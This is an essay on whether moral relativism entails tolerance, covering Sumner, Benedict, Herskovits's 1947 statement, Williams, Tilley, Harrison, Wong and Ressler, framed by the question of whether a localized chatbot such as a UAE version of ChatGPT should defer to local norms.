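# Relativism, tolerance and the moral reformer, and what they mean for AI that defers to local norms

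## What do relativism, tolerance and deference to local norms mean?

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. It has ancient roots, but philosophers gave it little separate attention until the twentieth century, when anthropologists were publishing detailed accounts of societies whose moral codes differed sharply from those of Europe and North America. Outside philosophy, people often conclude from relativism that cultures should leave one another alone. Companies that offer one chatbot worldwide now face a similar question about whether it should defer to local norms.

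Albergotti (2026) reported, in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, that in early 2026 OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. Other users in the country would keep the global version, changed only where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti illustrates the policy with a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user asks about gay rights. The chatbot can follow the local norm and tell the user that the request breaks the law, or it can answer as it would anywhere else and so, in effect, object to the norm. Someone who thinks it should follow the norm might appeal to any of three claims called relativism, each of which needs quite different support.

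### Three claims with one name

Descriptive relativism is the claim that people's moral beliefs differ deeply and widely from one society to another. In the standard example, which comes from the Greek historian Herodotus and is retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did. They answered that nothing would. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers, as the Greeks did, which horrified them. The story is weaker evidence for descriptive relativism than it seems if both peoples wanted to honour their dead and differed only about how. A descriptive relativist needs moral disagreements that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, which is why critics try so hard to trace moral differences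 back to circumstances or religious beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines metaethical relativism as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgment depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is morally wrong" may then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, with no further fact about whether polygamy is wrong independent of any society. Relativists differ from moral sceptics, who think nobody has moral knowledge, and from nihilists, who think nothing is right or wrong, because they hold that moral judgments can be true relative to a group. Philosophers generally agree that the metaethical claim does not follow directly from the descriptive one, since people can disagree about a question that has a single right answer. The usual argument therefore adds the premise that reason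 cannot settle the deepest of these disagreements.

Normative relativism is a claim about conduct. David Wong, a leading relativist, defines it in *Moral relativism* (1998) as the doctrine that it is wrong to pass judgment on, or interfere with, the practices of people whose moralities differ from one's own. Under the narrower definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may judge people who act on moral judgments we reject, but we should not interfere with them when reason does not or cannot resolve the disagreement.

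People can hold one of these claims without the others. A missionary may accept all the evidence of moral diversity and still believe in one true morality. A liberal may regard the duty not to interfere as a universal moral truth.

### Whose standards count

The plainest metaethical relativism is simple cultural relativism, which fits into one formula:

*An act is right if and only if the code of the agent's society permits it.*

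The agent is the person who acts. "If" means that society's permission is enough to make an act right, whatever outsiders think. "Only if" means that permission is also necessary, so an act that the code forbids is wrong even when the agent has excellent reasons for it. The code is the one that the society in fact accepts, whether or not it was wise to accept it.

Simple cultural relativism is a form of agent relativism, the view that the relevant standards are those of the person or society being judged. Appraiser relativists use the standards of the person or society making the judgment. The philosopher David Lyons distinguished the two views in a 1976 paper. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* formulates appraiser relativism as the view that a person's moral judgment is valid if and only if the norms of that person's own group support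 it.

Suppose a Callatian son eats his father's body, and a Greek who hears of it calls the act wrong. For an agent relativist, only the Callatian code matters. It permits the act, so the act is right and the Greek is mistaken. For an appraiser relativist, the Greek speaks truly because the Greek code forbids the act, and a Callatian who calls the same act right also speaks truly. An appraiser relativist may therefore have as many verdicts on one act as there are codes to judge it by, while an agent relativist has only one, provided the agent belongs to a single society. But as Lyons pointed out, a person may belong to several groups with conflicting norms. It would be hard to say, for example, which code applies to a Callatian brought up at the Persian court.

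Appraiser relativism is the more common position among philosophers. It allows opposite verdicts on the same act to both be true, which looks like a contradiction, so its defenders have had to explain why it is not. One explanation is that moral sentences contain an unstated reference to a moral code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* gives the example "It is wrong to sell people as slaves", which on this reading is short for "It is wrong to sell people as slaves relative to the moral code of …". The sentence is true if the code meant is the United Nations' human-rights code and false if it is the code of ancient Greece. The Greek and the Callatian therefore do not contradict each other. Lyons objected that, on this reading, they do not disagree either, though both believe they do. Other relativists, among them Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, hold that the sentence's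 content stays the same while its truth varies with the context.

### Why tolerance requires disapproval

To tolerate conduct is to refrain from interfering with it although one disapproves of it and could try to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* breaks the concept into an objection to the practice, reasons for accepting it that outweigh the objection without removing it, and a limit past which the reasons for rejecting it are stronger. Without the objection, leaving a practice alone is indifference or affirmation. If three Greeks leave the Callatiae alone, they may do so for different reasons. The first does not care how foreigners treat their dead, and the second has come to admire the custom. The only tolerant one is the third, who thinks it a horror but still believes that Greeks have no business stopping it.

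This definition makes it hard to derive tolerance from agent relativism. A Greek who becomes an agent relativist has to agree that the Callatian son acts rightly, and so has no moral objection to hold back. An appraiser relativist can still object, and so can be either tolerant or intolerant. Tolerance is also hard to reconcile with the part of Wong's definition of normative relativism that forbids passing judgment, because tolerating another culture's practices requires judging them.

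People who put up with a practice only because they are powerless to stop it are enduring it rather than tolerating it. But a weak minority can be tolerant if it would leave others alone even with the power to suppress them. So "could try to stop it" has to include what people would do if they had the means.

Not every objection can be a basis for tolerance. Suppose a racist refrains from discriminating for strategic reasons. If tolerance required only restraint, the racist would become more tolerant as the racism grew stronger, as long as the restraint held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this result by requiring objections to be reasonable in a minimal sense. On this view, the racist should give up the belief, not be praised for restraining it. Beyond this requirement, the concept of tolerance gives little help in deciding what to object to or where to draw the limit. The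 reasons for those decisions have to come from some other moral view, and two people who both believe in tolerance may disagree about almost every case.

### From anthropology to philosophy

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner was one of the first to argue at length for moral relativism. In *Folkways* (1906), he called a society's customary ways of doing things "folkways", and used "mores" for the folkways that people have come to connect with the welfare of the group. He argued that for those who live in a society, "right" can only mean conformity to its mores, and that there is no higher standard for judging the mores themselves. One chapter is titled "The Mores Can Make Anything Right and Prevent Condemnation of Anything". Sumner still considered some customs plainly harmful, such as food taboos that reduce a people's food supply. On his view, an observer could judge a custom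 harmful but had no independent standard for judging it wrong.

In the same years the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck reached relativism from the psychology of emotion. In *Ethical Relativity*, Westermarck (1932) treats moral disapproval as a kind of resentment and moral approval as a kindly feeling related to gratitude, and concludes that judgments with this origin cannot be objectively valid. He was more careful than most about using moral diversity as evidence. If peoples differ over killing aged parents because their living conditions differ, or over human sacrifice because their beliefs about the supernatural differ, their disagreement is not evidence against objectivity. He did count differences in how far people's altruism extends as evidence against it. Moral rules have come to cover ever larger circles of people, and he attributed this largely to wider sympathy and denied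 that it was comparable to scientific discovery.

Franz Boas had more influence than either of them on how Americans thought about other cultures. His relativism was primarily a method, in which the ethnographer tries to understand a custom through its place in the life of the people who practise it and keeps moral verdicts out of the description. Anthropologists call this method cultural relativism, but people can use it without accepting simple cultural relativism or any other view of moral truth. In *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, Brown (2008) finds Boas's own position on the larger doctrine somewhat ambiguous and says it was fully stated by his students, who found a ready audience among intellectuals disillusioned by the First World War.

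Ruth Benedict, one of those students, came very close to the simple formula. In *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, Benedict (1934) describes a Kwakiutl chief on the Northwest Coast of America whose sister and niece never came back from a trip to Victoria. The chief gathered a war party, which found seven men and two children asleep, killed them and felt good about it afterwards. Nobody thought the victims had caused his relatives' deaths. The Kwakiutl approved of this as a way to answer the insult of bereavement, and anyone repelled by it was the deviant. Benedict calls morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits" and says that "it is morally good" and "it is habitual" have historically been synonymous.

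Melville Herskovits, another of Boas's students, argued that no one judges neutrally because people interpret experience through their enculturation, the process by which a society passes its values and emotional habits to the next generation. He concluded that no single value system can be used to judge all the others. Boas's school as a whole also held that anthropologists had a duty to show and encourage tolerance. It thus combined descriptive, metaethical and normative claims, most publicly in a 1947 statement by the American Anthropological Association. Few anthropologists now accept all three, and Brown defends cultural relativism only as a rule of thumb.

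Later defenders of relativism work from narrower premises. Gilbert Harman argues that saying a person ought to do something implies that the person has a motivating reason to do it. He thinks people are likely to have such reasons only if they have entered into an implicit agreement with others, so these judgments hold only among the parties to an agreement. (Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* uses "normative moral relativism" for the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, rather than for a claim about interference.) Wong contrasts moralities centred on family and community with moralities centred on individual rights, and defends a pluralistic relativism, on which several moralities are true but human nature limits which ones can be. Jesse Prinz, whose view is closer to Westermarck's, holds that an act is wrong if and only if an observer has a sentiment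 of disapproval towards it. Because sentiments conflict, "X is right" and "X is wrong" can both be true when each is spoken by someone with the matching sentiment.

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, J. David Velleman (2015) argues that each community builds up its own repertoire of possible actions and its own reasons for them. He doubts that distant communities share enough to contradict each other. The Kikuyu and the Mbuti, two African peoples, differ over female circumcision. On his account, they have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women, but there is no proposition that one people affirms and the other denies. Velleman observes that "Female circumcision is wrong" still guides action when an Mbuti says it, whereas "Female circumcision is wrong for the Mbuti" does not.

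### Deference and progress in AI systems

An AI system practises cultural deference when it uses the norms of the user's society to guide what it says or does. Developers can combine deference with a floor, a set of limits that the system keeps whatever the local norms are. For example, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localized systems should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values, but may not enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. In ChatGPT, localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, makes an exception to this rule for legal compliance, which covers the hypothetical question about gay rights. A norm written into law can therefore change the answers more than one that rests on custom.

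Progress alignment is the different aim of training AI systems to follow or anticipate improvement in human values instead of fixing the values of one moment. In a society that accepted slavery, a deferential system without a moral floor would treat slavery as permissible until the society rejected it. A system that succeeded at progress alignment would oppose slavery while abolitionists were still a minority.

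## Does relativism entail tolerance?

### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

While the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned it not to write the values of one civilisation into a document for the whole world. The association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), written by Melville Herskovits, is a much-debated attempt to argue from the relativity of morals to respect for other cultures. Herskovits told the association's president, in a letter quoted in Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary*, that he had revised a draft written for UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, so that the association could forward it to the Commission on Human Rights. The statement appeared in the name of the executive board, but Englund points out in *Human rights* (2016) that the members never voted on it.

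Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without simply listing the values of Western Europe and America. He answered with three propositions. First, people develop their personalities through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must respect cultural differences. Second, science supports this respect, because "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered". Third, standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration built on one culture's moral code would be less applicable to mankind as a whole. He concluded that worldwide standards must start from the idea that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom".

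The appeal to science is the weak point, because if no technique can show that one culture is worse than another, none can show that each deserves respect either. Herskovits also had a political argument, which does not depend on relativism. Europeans and Americans had used the supposed inferiority of other peoples to justify exploiting them and taking away their self-government, so those peoples had good reason to distrust what Europeans and Americans said about freedom. Englund thinks this argument was central to the statement, and that the statement is less relativist than its reputation suggests. Herskovits even complained that colonisers had overlooked a "hard core of similarities between cultures".

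Herskovits made one exception. Where a political system denies citizens a part in their government or sets out to conquer weaker peoples, he wrote, "underlying cultural values" might lead its people to recognise what their government was doing and restrain it. Julian Steward, an anthropologist at Columbia University, suspected that this was a loophole for excluding Nazi Germany. In a published reply to the American Anthropological Association, he called it "the fatal breach in the dyke". He argued that anthropologists must either tolerate everything and not interfere, or fight intolerance and conquest in all their forms and decide where to draw the line. Steward doubted that his colleagues meant to approve the caste system of India or the racial caste system of the United States. He also reminded them that they taught that a culture's values are interconnected, which makes it hard to use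 some of them to correct the others. If the association did not favour tolerating every cultural value, it disapproved of some, even though it maintained that science offers no basis for value judgments.

The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. Its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), which the members did vote on, took the Universal Declaration as its baseline and accepted a responsibility to "protest and oppose" whenever a society denies its own members or others the chance to realise their capacity for culture. It recognised a right of peoples to shape their own way of life only so long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* describes human rights as inherent in human existence. It adds that no jurisdiction ought to impose its own interpretation of them on another,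 but it does not base this on a claim that cultures cannot be ranked.

### The inference step by step

Many people who have never heard of Herskovits reason in much the same way. Their inference has five steps:

1. Moral standards are relative to cultures.
2. So one culture's morality is as good as another's.
3. So we cannot impose our morality on the people of other cultures.
4. To refrain from imposing our morality on others is to tolerate them.
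5. So we ought to tolerate the people of other cultures.

Critics have attacked the inference at the words "ought", "as good as" and "impose".

In *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 introduction to ethics, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that what he called vulgar relativism contradicts itself. This view holds that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", which in turn means, roughly, that something helps the society to function. From this it concludes that people in one society are wrong to condemn or interfere with the values of another. His objection was that this conclusion is a rule for everyone, whatever their society, and that the first claim leaves no room for such a rule.

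Williams used the Ashanti of West Africa to show how people miss the inconsistency in vulgar relativism. They start by granting that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti. They take this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. This conclusion is the kind of moral judgment they began by ruling out. A vulgar relativist can say at most that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for the outsiders' own society, meaning useful to it. Williams thought that nobody meant this, and that it was probably not true either.

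If morality is supposed to help a society to function, it is hard to say when a society has survived. If a society is defined as a group with certain values, it cannot outlive those values, but this is true only by definition. If survival means that its people live and have descendants, many societies survive great changes in their values. Williams complained that some Welsh nationalists managed to suggest that forgetting Welsh would be fatal to the Welsh people. Between these extremes he found serious empirical claims, for example that ending one practice may unravel much of a people's life and leave them alive but without hope. Anyone thinking of interfering needs to know whether such claims are true, but still has to decide what to do.

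Williams also wanted relativists to think about real confrontations. Cortez's soldiers were horrified by the Aztec temples of sacrifice they found in Mexico. Williams refused to call their horror parochial, since it indicated that they saw the Aztecs as men and not as wild animals. To the objection that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico, he answered that this is itself a non-relative moral judgment, and that it does not settle what they should have done once they were there. A burglar who finds the homeowner trying to murder someone may intervene even though he is trespassing. Williams agreed that many societies had interfered without understanding, and often more brutally than the people they were trying to stop. He denied only that the nature of morality itself rules out interference.

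His charge of inconsistency holds only if the "ought" applies to everyone. Bennigson (1999) defends the vulgar relativist on this point in *The Truth in Vulgar Relativism*, and Ressler (2008) summarises the defence in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited*. Someone who says that the British ought not to interfere with the Ashanti may mean that British standards forbid it, which is consistent with relativism. But British standards might have permitted or required interference. Bennigson reaches tolerance by combining agent relativism with principles that people already hold about when they may interfere with others, so the argument depends on a moral premise as well as on relativism.

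### "As good as" and "impose"

Geoffrey Harrison, whose 1976 article *Relativism and Tolerance* is Ressler's starting point, found the mistake earlier in the inference. He distinguished observers of moral systems from participants in them. Relativism is a theory about moralities, and an observer can judge whether it is true without adopting any of them. But anyone who practises or recommends tolerance is acting as a participant in a morality. So a relativist, speaking only as a relativist, can say nothing for or against tolerance.

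Harrison thought that people miss the distinction because "one morality is as good as another" has two meanings. An observer may mean that the two moralities are equally consistent, equally coherent or equally hard to deduce from the facts, which implies nothing about how to treat anybody. A participant may mean that they are equally good morally, which sounds like a reason for tolerance. But relativism does not support the participant's claim, and a participant can hardly make it sincerely, because adopting a morality involves rejecting the parts of rival moralities that conflict with it.

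Harrison argued that settling who decides is part of deciding what to do, not a step that comes before it. This answers a defender of the inference who might say that under relativism nobody is in a position to decide between moralities, and that tolerance is what remains when nobody decides. In Harrison's example, a doctor is treating a child who needs a blood transfusion that the parents oppose on religious grounds. If the doctor leaves the matter to the parents, the doctor has decided to withhold the transfusion unless they agree. A government that leaves another people's customs alone has likewise made a decision, for which it needs moral reasons.

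The word "impose" is the subject of John Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, who distinguishes three things that people may mean when they say that we cannot impose our morality on another culture:

- We cannot say that its members have the same obligations as we do and be confident that this is true.
- We cannot force them to meet a moral demand simply because we are subject to it.
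- We cannot make them victims of our morality, that is, harm innocent people because of our moral views.

Relativism supports only the claim about what we can truly say, while tolerance means not forcing or harming people. The inference seems to work because "impose" concerns what we can truly say in step 3 and how we act in step 4.

Tilley illustrates the gap with the Tatars of seventeenth-century Crimea, who raided the Russians and Cossacks every year and sold their captives as slaves throughout the Ottoman Empire. The Tatars thought this permissible, and some probably thought it a duty. Suppose they become relativists. They can then accept that "We are obliged to raid and enslave people" is true of Tatars but false of Russians. So they no longer impose their morality on the Russians in the sense of claiming that it binds them. But they can still raid the Russians, because the raids never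 depended on Russians having an obligation to raid.

### A tolerant society and an intolerant one

The usual textbook objection is simpler: under simple cultural relativism, whether people ought to be tolerant depends on their society's code. In an imagined society called the Valley, the code requires members to leave their neighbours' customs alone, while in another, the Hills, it requires them to break into their neighbours' shrines and smash them. "People ought to be tolerant" is then true in the Valley and false in the Hills, where someone who spares a shrine out of respect for the neighbours does wrong.

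Relativism also does not guarantee that any society is like the Valley. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, relativism by itself does not entail that the sentence is true anywhere. A relativist could make an exception and hold that tolerance is the one objective moral truth, but would then have to explain why only tolerance has this status.

If the people of the Valley are agent relativists, they have to agree that the raiders who smash their shrines act rightly. Tilley (1998), in *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*, describes a similar culture, whose members use violence to destroy the societies they despise, and notes that such a case is especially embarrassing for agent relativists who recommend their theory as a cure for intolerance. An appraiser relativist in the Valley can still condemn the raid, but has to grant that the raiders speak just as truly when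 they call it right.

In his earlier article, however, Tilley argues that the textbook objection is unfair to relativists because it assumes that custom is enough to make an act right. When relativists say that morality is "relative to" custom, they may mean only that an act must be customary in the agent's society to be right. Being a bachelor is relative to marital status in this weaker sense, since a bachelor must be unmarried but not every unmarried person is a bachelor. If custom is necessary for rightness but not sufficient, the raids may be customary in the Hills and still not be right. The weaker reading also avoids the absurd result that people could settle any moral question by taking a poll.

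Herskovits and other relativists often wrote as if custom were sufficient, but Tilley argues that they should be read as charitably as utilitarians are. Some utilitarians have spoken of "the greatest good of the greatest number", which taken literally requires people to maximise two different things at once. Critics look for a better formulation rather than hold utilitarians to those words.

His complaint is fair, but it supports tolerance less than it seems to. If an act is right only if it is customary, then sparing the shrines is not right in the Hills, because it is not customary there. And if tolerance is not right in the Hills, it cannot be true there that people ought to be tolerant. On the weaker reading, relativists don't have to say that the raids are right, but "people ought to be tolerant" is still false in the Hills, so a more modest version of the textbook objection survives.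 Tilley's own argument against the inference rests on the word "impose" and does not depend on how relativists formulate their view.

### Contempt and rivalry

Benito Mussolini drew nearly the opposite conclusion from relativism. In a passage Tilley quotes, he says that nothing is more relativistic than fascism, since relativists have contempt for people who claim to possess an objective and immortal truth. He adds that all ideologies are of equal value, and that the modern relativist infers from this that everyone has the right to create an ideology and try to enforce it "with all the energy of which he is capable".

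Mussolini's inference is invalid, and so is the one he reverses, because relativism entails neither that everyone has a right to enforce an ideology nor that everyone has a duty not to. Tilley uses the passage instead as evidence against the idea that people who accept relativism will in practice leave others alone. He admits that Mussolini may not have held exactly the anthropologists' relativism. One dictator is also very little evidence about how relativists in general behave, which is a question for psychologists. But his example shows that a person can believe all moralities have equal standing and take that as permission to fight.

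Ressler asks whether such a person must be making a mistake. Harrison had separated the observer from the participant by assuming, dogmatically by his own admission, that no values follow from facts. Ressler therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that facts do constrain our values. Someone who sees as an observer that rival moralities have equal standing would then be a hypocrite to treat them as unequal when acting. Ressler calls this a mirroring requirement, meaning that the person's response must reflect the equality they have recognised. He is not convinced that the requirement exists, but grants it because it gives defenders of tolerance their best chance.

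Even so, tolerance is only one response that would meet it. People who welcome the equality will treat all moral systems as equally good. People who deplore it may conclude that all of them, including their own, are equally bad, and become apathetic or contemptuous. Others may regard it as a neutral fact. Athletes can respect their opponents as equals, even as friends, and still do their best to crush them. A relativist can likewise accept that a rival morality has equal standing and compete with it for followers and resources. Ressler notes that this competition could turn murderous, with each side trying to destroy the others to end the diversity itself.

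The response that Ressler counts as tolerant is also closer to approval than to tolerance, since a person who regards all moral systems as equally good has little to object to. The relativists who still have something to tolerate are those who prefer their own morality while granting others equal standing, and these are the relativists who might choose rivalry instead.

### Tolerance without relativism

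People worried that tolerance leads to relativism before anyone hoped for the reverse. In the late seventeenth century John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* that the state should not force people into a religion. Ressler, drawing on work by Adam Wolfson, relates Locke's three main reasons: there is no evidence that God entrusted the care of souls to rulers; force cannot make anyone believe; and since princes disagree about which religion is true, people who followed the religion of their court would have little hope of finding the true one. The clergyman Jonas Proast answered that such tolerance would end in moral relativism, and Locke's appeal to disagreement among princes troubled him most. Locke had given him some cause for alarm by writing that every church is orthodox to itself and erroneous or heretical to others.

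Locke replied by limiting what he asked people to tolerate. He wanted the authorities to leave alone religious differences that reason cannot settle and that do not affect salvation, such as how people cut their hair, what they eat on a journey or how a priest baptised them. He thought reason could discover the nature of the good, so he did not extend the same tolerance to differences about it. He also denied it to atheists, because he thought that promises could not bind them and that society depends on promises.

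This reply lets Locke avoid relativism, but Ressler doubts that it can help people who also want to tolerate moral differences, since they cannot assume that reason settles what is good. Locke's point about force is more useful to them. If force cannot change what people believe, even a ruler who is certain that he knows the one true religion has a reason not to persecute anyone. Someone who is certain about morality can make a similar argument, at least where the aim of interfering would be to change people's convictions rather than to protect a victim.

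Ressler adds a general argument that tolerance does not presuppose relativism. A tolerant person either knows what is correct in the matter or does not. Those who do not know may be tolerant for fear of suppressing the truth, but their ignorance does not show that the competing views are equally valid, which is what a relativist would have to claim. Those who know that one view is correct are tolerating an error, perhaps out of respect for other people's right to think for themselves. Those who know that no view is correct hold a kind of nihilism. Tolerance fits with relativism only for those who know that several views are correct, and they were relativists, or at least pluralists, before they became tolerant.

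Relativists can still argue that objectivism is less tolerant. Objectivists hold that some moral judgments are true for everyone, whatever the local code, so they may seem bound to interfere with any culture that does what they believe is absolutely wrong. Tilley replies that judging an act wrong is different from judging that one must stop it. An objectivist might consistently hold that people should interfere only when an act seriously violates someone's autonomy or causes significant injury, the act is not done to defend an innocent person, and interference is likely to remedy the harm. This objectivist would seldom interfere with other cultures, however many of their customs seemed wrong. They would sometimes intervene, against child abuse for instance, but few people would call that the vice of intolerance. Objectivists can also hold that everyone ought to be tolerant, whatever their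 local code, and relativists cannot.

Herskovits's case against objectivism was historical. In the statement he wrote for the American Anthropological Association, he said that most peoples are willing to live and let live. In Europe and America, he argued, economic expansion, control of armaments and an evangelical religion had turned the recognition of cultural differences into a call to action, and philosophers who believed in absolute values had reinforced this tendency. He may well be right about the colonial period. But the colonisers who acted on moral conviction believed both that their morality was true and that they had a duty to spread it, and an objectivist can reject that duty.

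*The Way Things Go*, a more recent defence of relativism, revives the charge that objectivists are intolerant, using an example about food. Beth says there is nothing wrong with eating black pudding, but Alice's moral standard forbids it. If Alice is an objectivist of the simplest kind, she has to think that one of them is mistaken, which the paper argues makes her intolerant. If she judges Beth's remark by Beth's standard, she has to call it true and suspend her own judgment, which would be far too tolerant if the subject were slavery or torture. The paper therefore recommends a form of relativism in which Alice judges the remark by the standard that is relevant when she assesses it, normally her own. This may be a good account of how people assess moral claims, but the charge against objectivists depends on treating the belief that Beth is mistaken as intolerant in itself. If tolerance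 means not interfering with what one disapproves of, Alice can think Beth is mistaken and still tolerate her eating black pudding.

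## Can relativism support tolerance if another moral premise is added?

Relativism alone does not entail tolerance, so a relativist who wants to argue for tolerance has to add a moral premise. David Wong did this in 1984, and Thomas Bennigson did it in 1999 with a different premise and a different kind of relativism. Their critics ask whether relativism still contributes anything to the argument once the premise is added.

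### Wong's argument

Under Wong's premise, the justification principle, we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Ressler reports that Wong derived it from Immanuel Kant's view that we owe respect to people's capacity to govern themselves by reason. People cannot block interference by rejecting a justification out of ignorance or bad reasoning, because the test is whether they would have reason to accept it if they knew the facts and reasoned well.

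Written out in full, the argument is:

1. We should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them, were they rational and well informed.
2. Some moral values have authority in our society but not in another, and neither logic nor facts would give the members of the other society a reason to accept them.
3. Our only justification for a certain interference in that society appeals to such values.
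4. So we should not interfere in that way.

Premise 1 is moral and premise 2 is relativist. Premise 3 is about the particular case, so it needs checking each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the justification principle is already a kind of tolerance principle, and that relativism is supposed to give it a broader scope.

Wong thought this argument escapes Williams's and Harrison's objections to deriving tolerance from relativism. His rule comes from premise 1, which people accept as participants in their own morality and need not regard as binding on everyone.

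### A society that restricts its press

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with two societies. The claim that individuals have a right to freedom of speech is true in our society but false and unjustified in the other, which restricts its press for the good of the community. In the example, our government is considering trade sanctions to make the other government lift its restrictions.

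If relativism is false, free speech may be a universal right, and the evidence for it may be available to any reasonable and well-informed person. Officials who censor the press would then be making a mistake they would recognise if they knew more or reasoned better. We could justify sanctions to them if the sanctions were likely to work without doing too much harm, so the justification principle would not rule out the sanctions. If relativism is true, the officials may know all the facts, reason perfectly and still have no reason to accept a right to free speech. Any case we made for sanctions would then appeal to our values, which have no authority for them, so the principle would forbid the sanctions. The censorship and the principle are the same in both cases, so the different result comes from whether relativism is true.

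This protection covers only restrictions that the society's own standards support. Suppose the officials wrongly believe that a free press would cause riots. If they were well informed, their own concern for the community would give them a reason to lift the restrictions. Or suppose they use censorship to hide the theft of public money. Outsiders could then object without mentioning a right to free speech. In both cases premise 3 is false and the argument does not apply.

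Relativism protects the officials from outsiders, but it may also give people inside the society less protection from the officials. Suppose the officials also accept the justification principle and jail an editor for printing a banned story. If free speech were a universal right, they could not justify the sentence to a rational and well-informed editor. If relativism is true, perhaps they can, because the standards that support censorship may have authority for the editor as a member of the same society.

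The principle also has an awkward result when one society attacks another. The code of the Hills, the imagined society that smashes its neighbours' shrines, may give the raiders no reason to stop, however rational and well informed they are. If so, the people of the Valley cannot give the raiders a justification for stopping them, and the principle, as worded, requires the Valley to let them through. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people who adopt the principle need to make an exception for defence or say that resisting an attack does not count as interference. Objectivists have less need of an exception, since they can say that the raiders would see their mistake if they were rational and well informed.

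### Can a relativist keep a Kantian principle?

Kant thought that moral requirements bind every rational being, so a relativist who borrows a principle from him may have given up the grounds for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong replies that relativists might still have reason to accept the principle, perhaps on grounds unrelated to Kant. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, because people often keep a principle after abandoning the theory that led them to it. Many former believers, for example, still think they should give to the poor.

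But relativism also makes the principle more demanding. On Kant's view, people who act rightly have reasons that any rational person could accept, so they give up little by promising not to interfere without such reasons. Relativists expect that they will sometimes act rightly by their own society's standards but be unable to give the other person a reason to agree. Each time this happens, following the principle means not acting on their own values. Someone who accepted the principle while believing in universal reason might find it too demanding after becoming a relativist and give it up, so Wong's argument works only for people who would keep the principle.

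### Whom the principle binds

Even if relativists can accept the justification principle, not every society does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wong's argument is relevant only to people whose society accepts the principle, and so does not establish a general connection between relativism and tolerance. The people of the Valley may accept the principle and conclude that they should leave other countries' press laws alone, but nobody in the Hills accepts it, so the argument gives them no reason to spare a shrine.

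Wong could avoid this result by making the principle an exception to relativism, but he would then have to defend the exception. In a master's thesis, *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance*, 鍾 (2021) also criticises Wong's argument over the principle's universality, and looks to Wong's later work for a closer link between relativism and tolerance.

Wong (2023) openly accepts this limit in the later *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, where his argument for normative relativism is "contingent upon the acceptance of certain values" and on the adoption of metaethical relativism. Someone who rejects the values can therefore accept Wong's view of moral truth and still reject his conclusion about conduct. Someone who accepts the values can also reject the conclusion if they believe in what Wong calls universalism, the view that there is a single true or most justified morality.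 He prefers this word to "absolutism", which can also mean that some moral rules, such as "Never lie", have no exceptions.

In the 2023 book, Wong also distinguishes this argument from the confused reasoning that people sometimes attribute to normative relativists. He does not think normative relativism can simply mean leaving others alone. He discusses female genital cutting and abortion at length, and relies on the value of accommodation, which requires more than non-interference and which he defends on other grounds.

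### Does relativism do any of the work?

Ressler questions any argument that reaches tolerance by adding a principle to relativism. If the same principle would also lead to tolerance when combined with mere disagreement about what is right, then the tolerance comes mainly from the principle rather than from relativism. He notes that Bennigson saw this problem in Wong's argument.

Wong's argument supports less tolerance if it rests on mere disagreement instead of relativism. Many people who disagree with us would change their minds if they knew more or reasoned better, and the justification principle allows us to interfere with them even though they object now. The argument needs disagreements that would remain among rational and well-informed people, but someone can believe in such disagreements without being a relativist. Suppose a religious believer thinks that God has given everyone a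 right to free speech but has revealed this only to some, and that the rest have no reason to believe it. The believer could not justify sanctions to well-informed officials who had received no revelation, so the justification principle, if the believer accepted it, would forbid the sanctions even though the believer thinks the right is universal.

So Wong's argument needs only the claim that some moral justifications give other people no reason to agree, however rational and well informed they are. Most arguments for relativism use a similar claim as a premise and conclude that moral truth varies between societies, but Wong's argument for tolerance does not need that conclusion. Whether it requires relativism therefore depends on how relativism is defined. If relativism is a view about justification, premise 2 is a relativist claim and the argument requires it. If relativism is a view about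 truth, it is one possible reason for believing premise 2, and the believer in revelation has a different reason for believing it.

Wong has a partial answer to Ressler's doubt. His main argument for relativism is that it forms part of the best explanation of the most difficult moral disagreements. Universalists who accept premise 2 must explain why rational, well-informed people would fail to recognise the one true morality, while relativists already have an explanation. If theirs is the best explanation, relativism gives people a better reason to believe premise 2 than they would otherwise have, even though other views are compatible with that premise.

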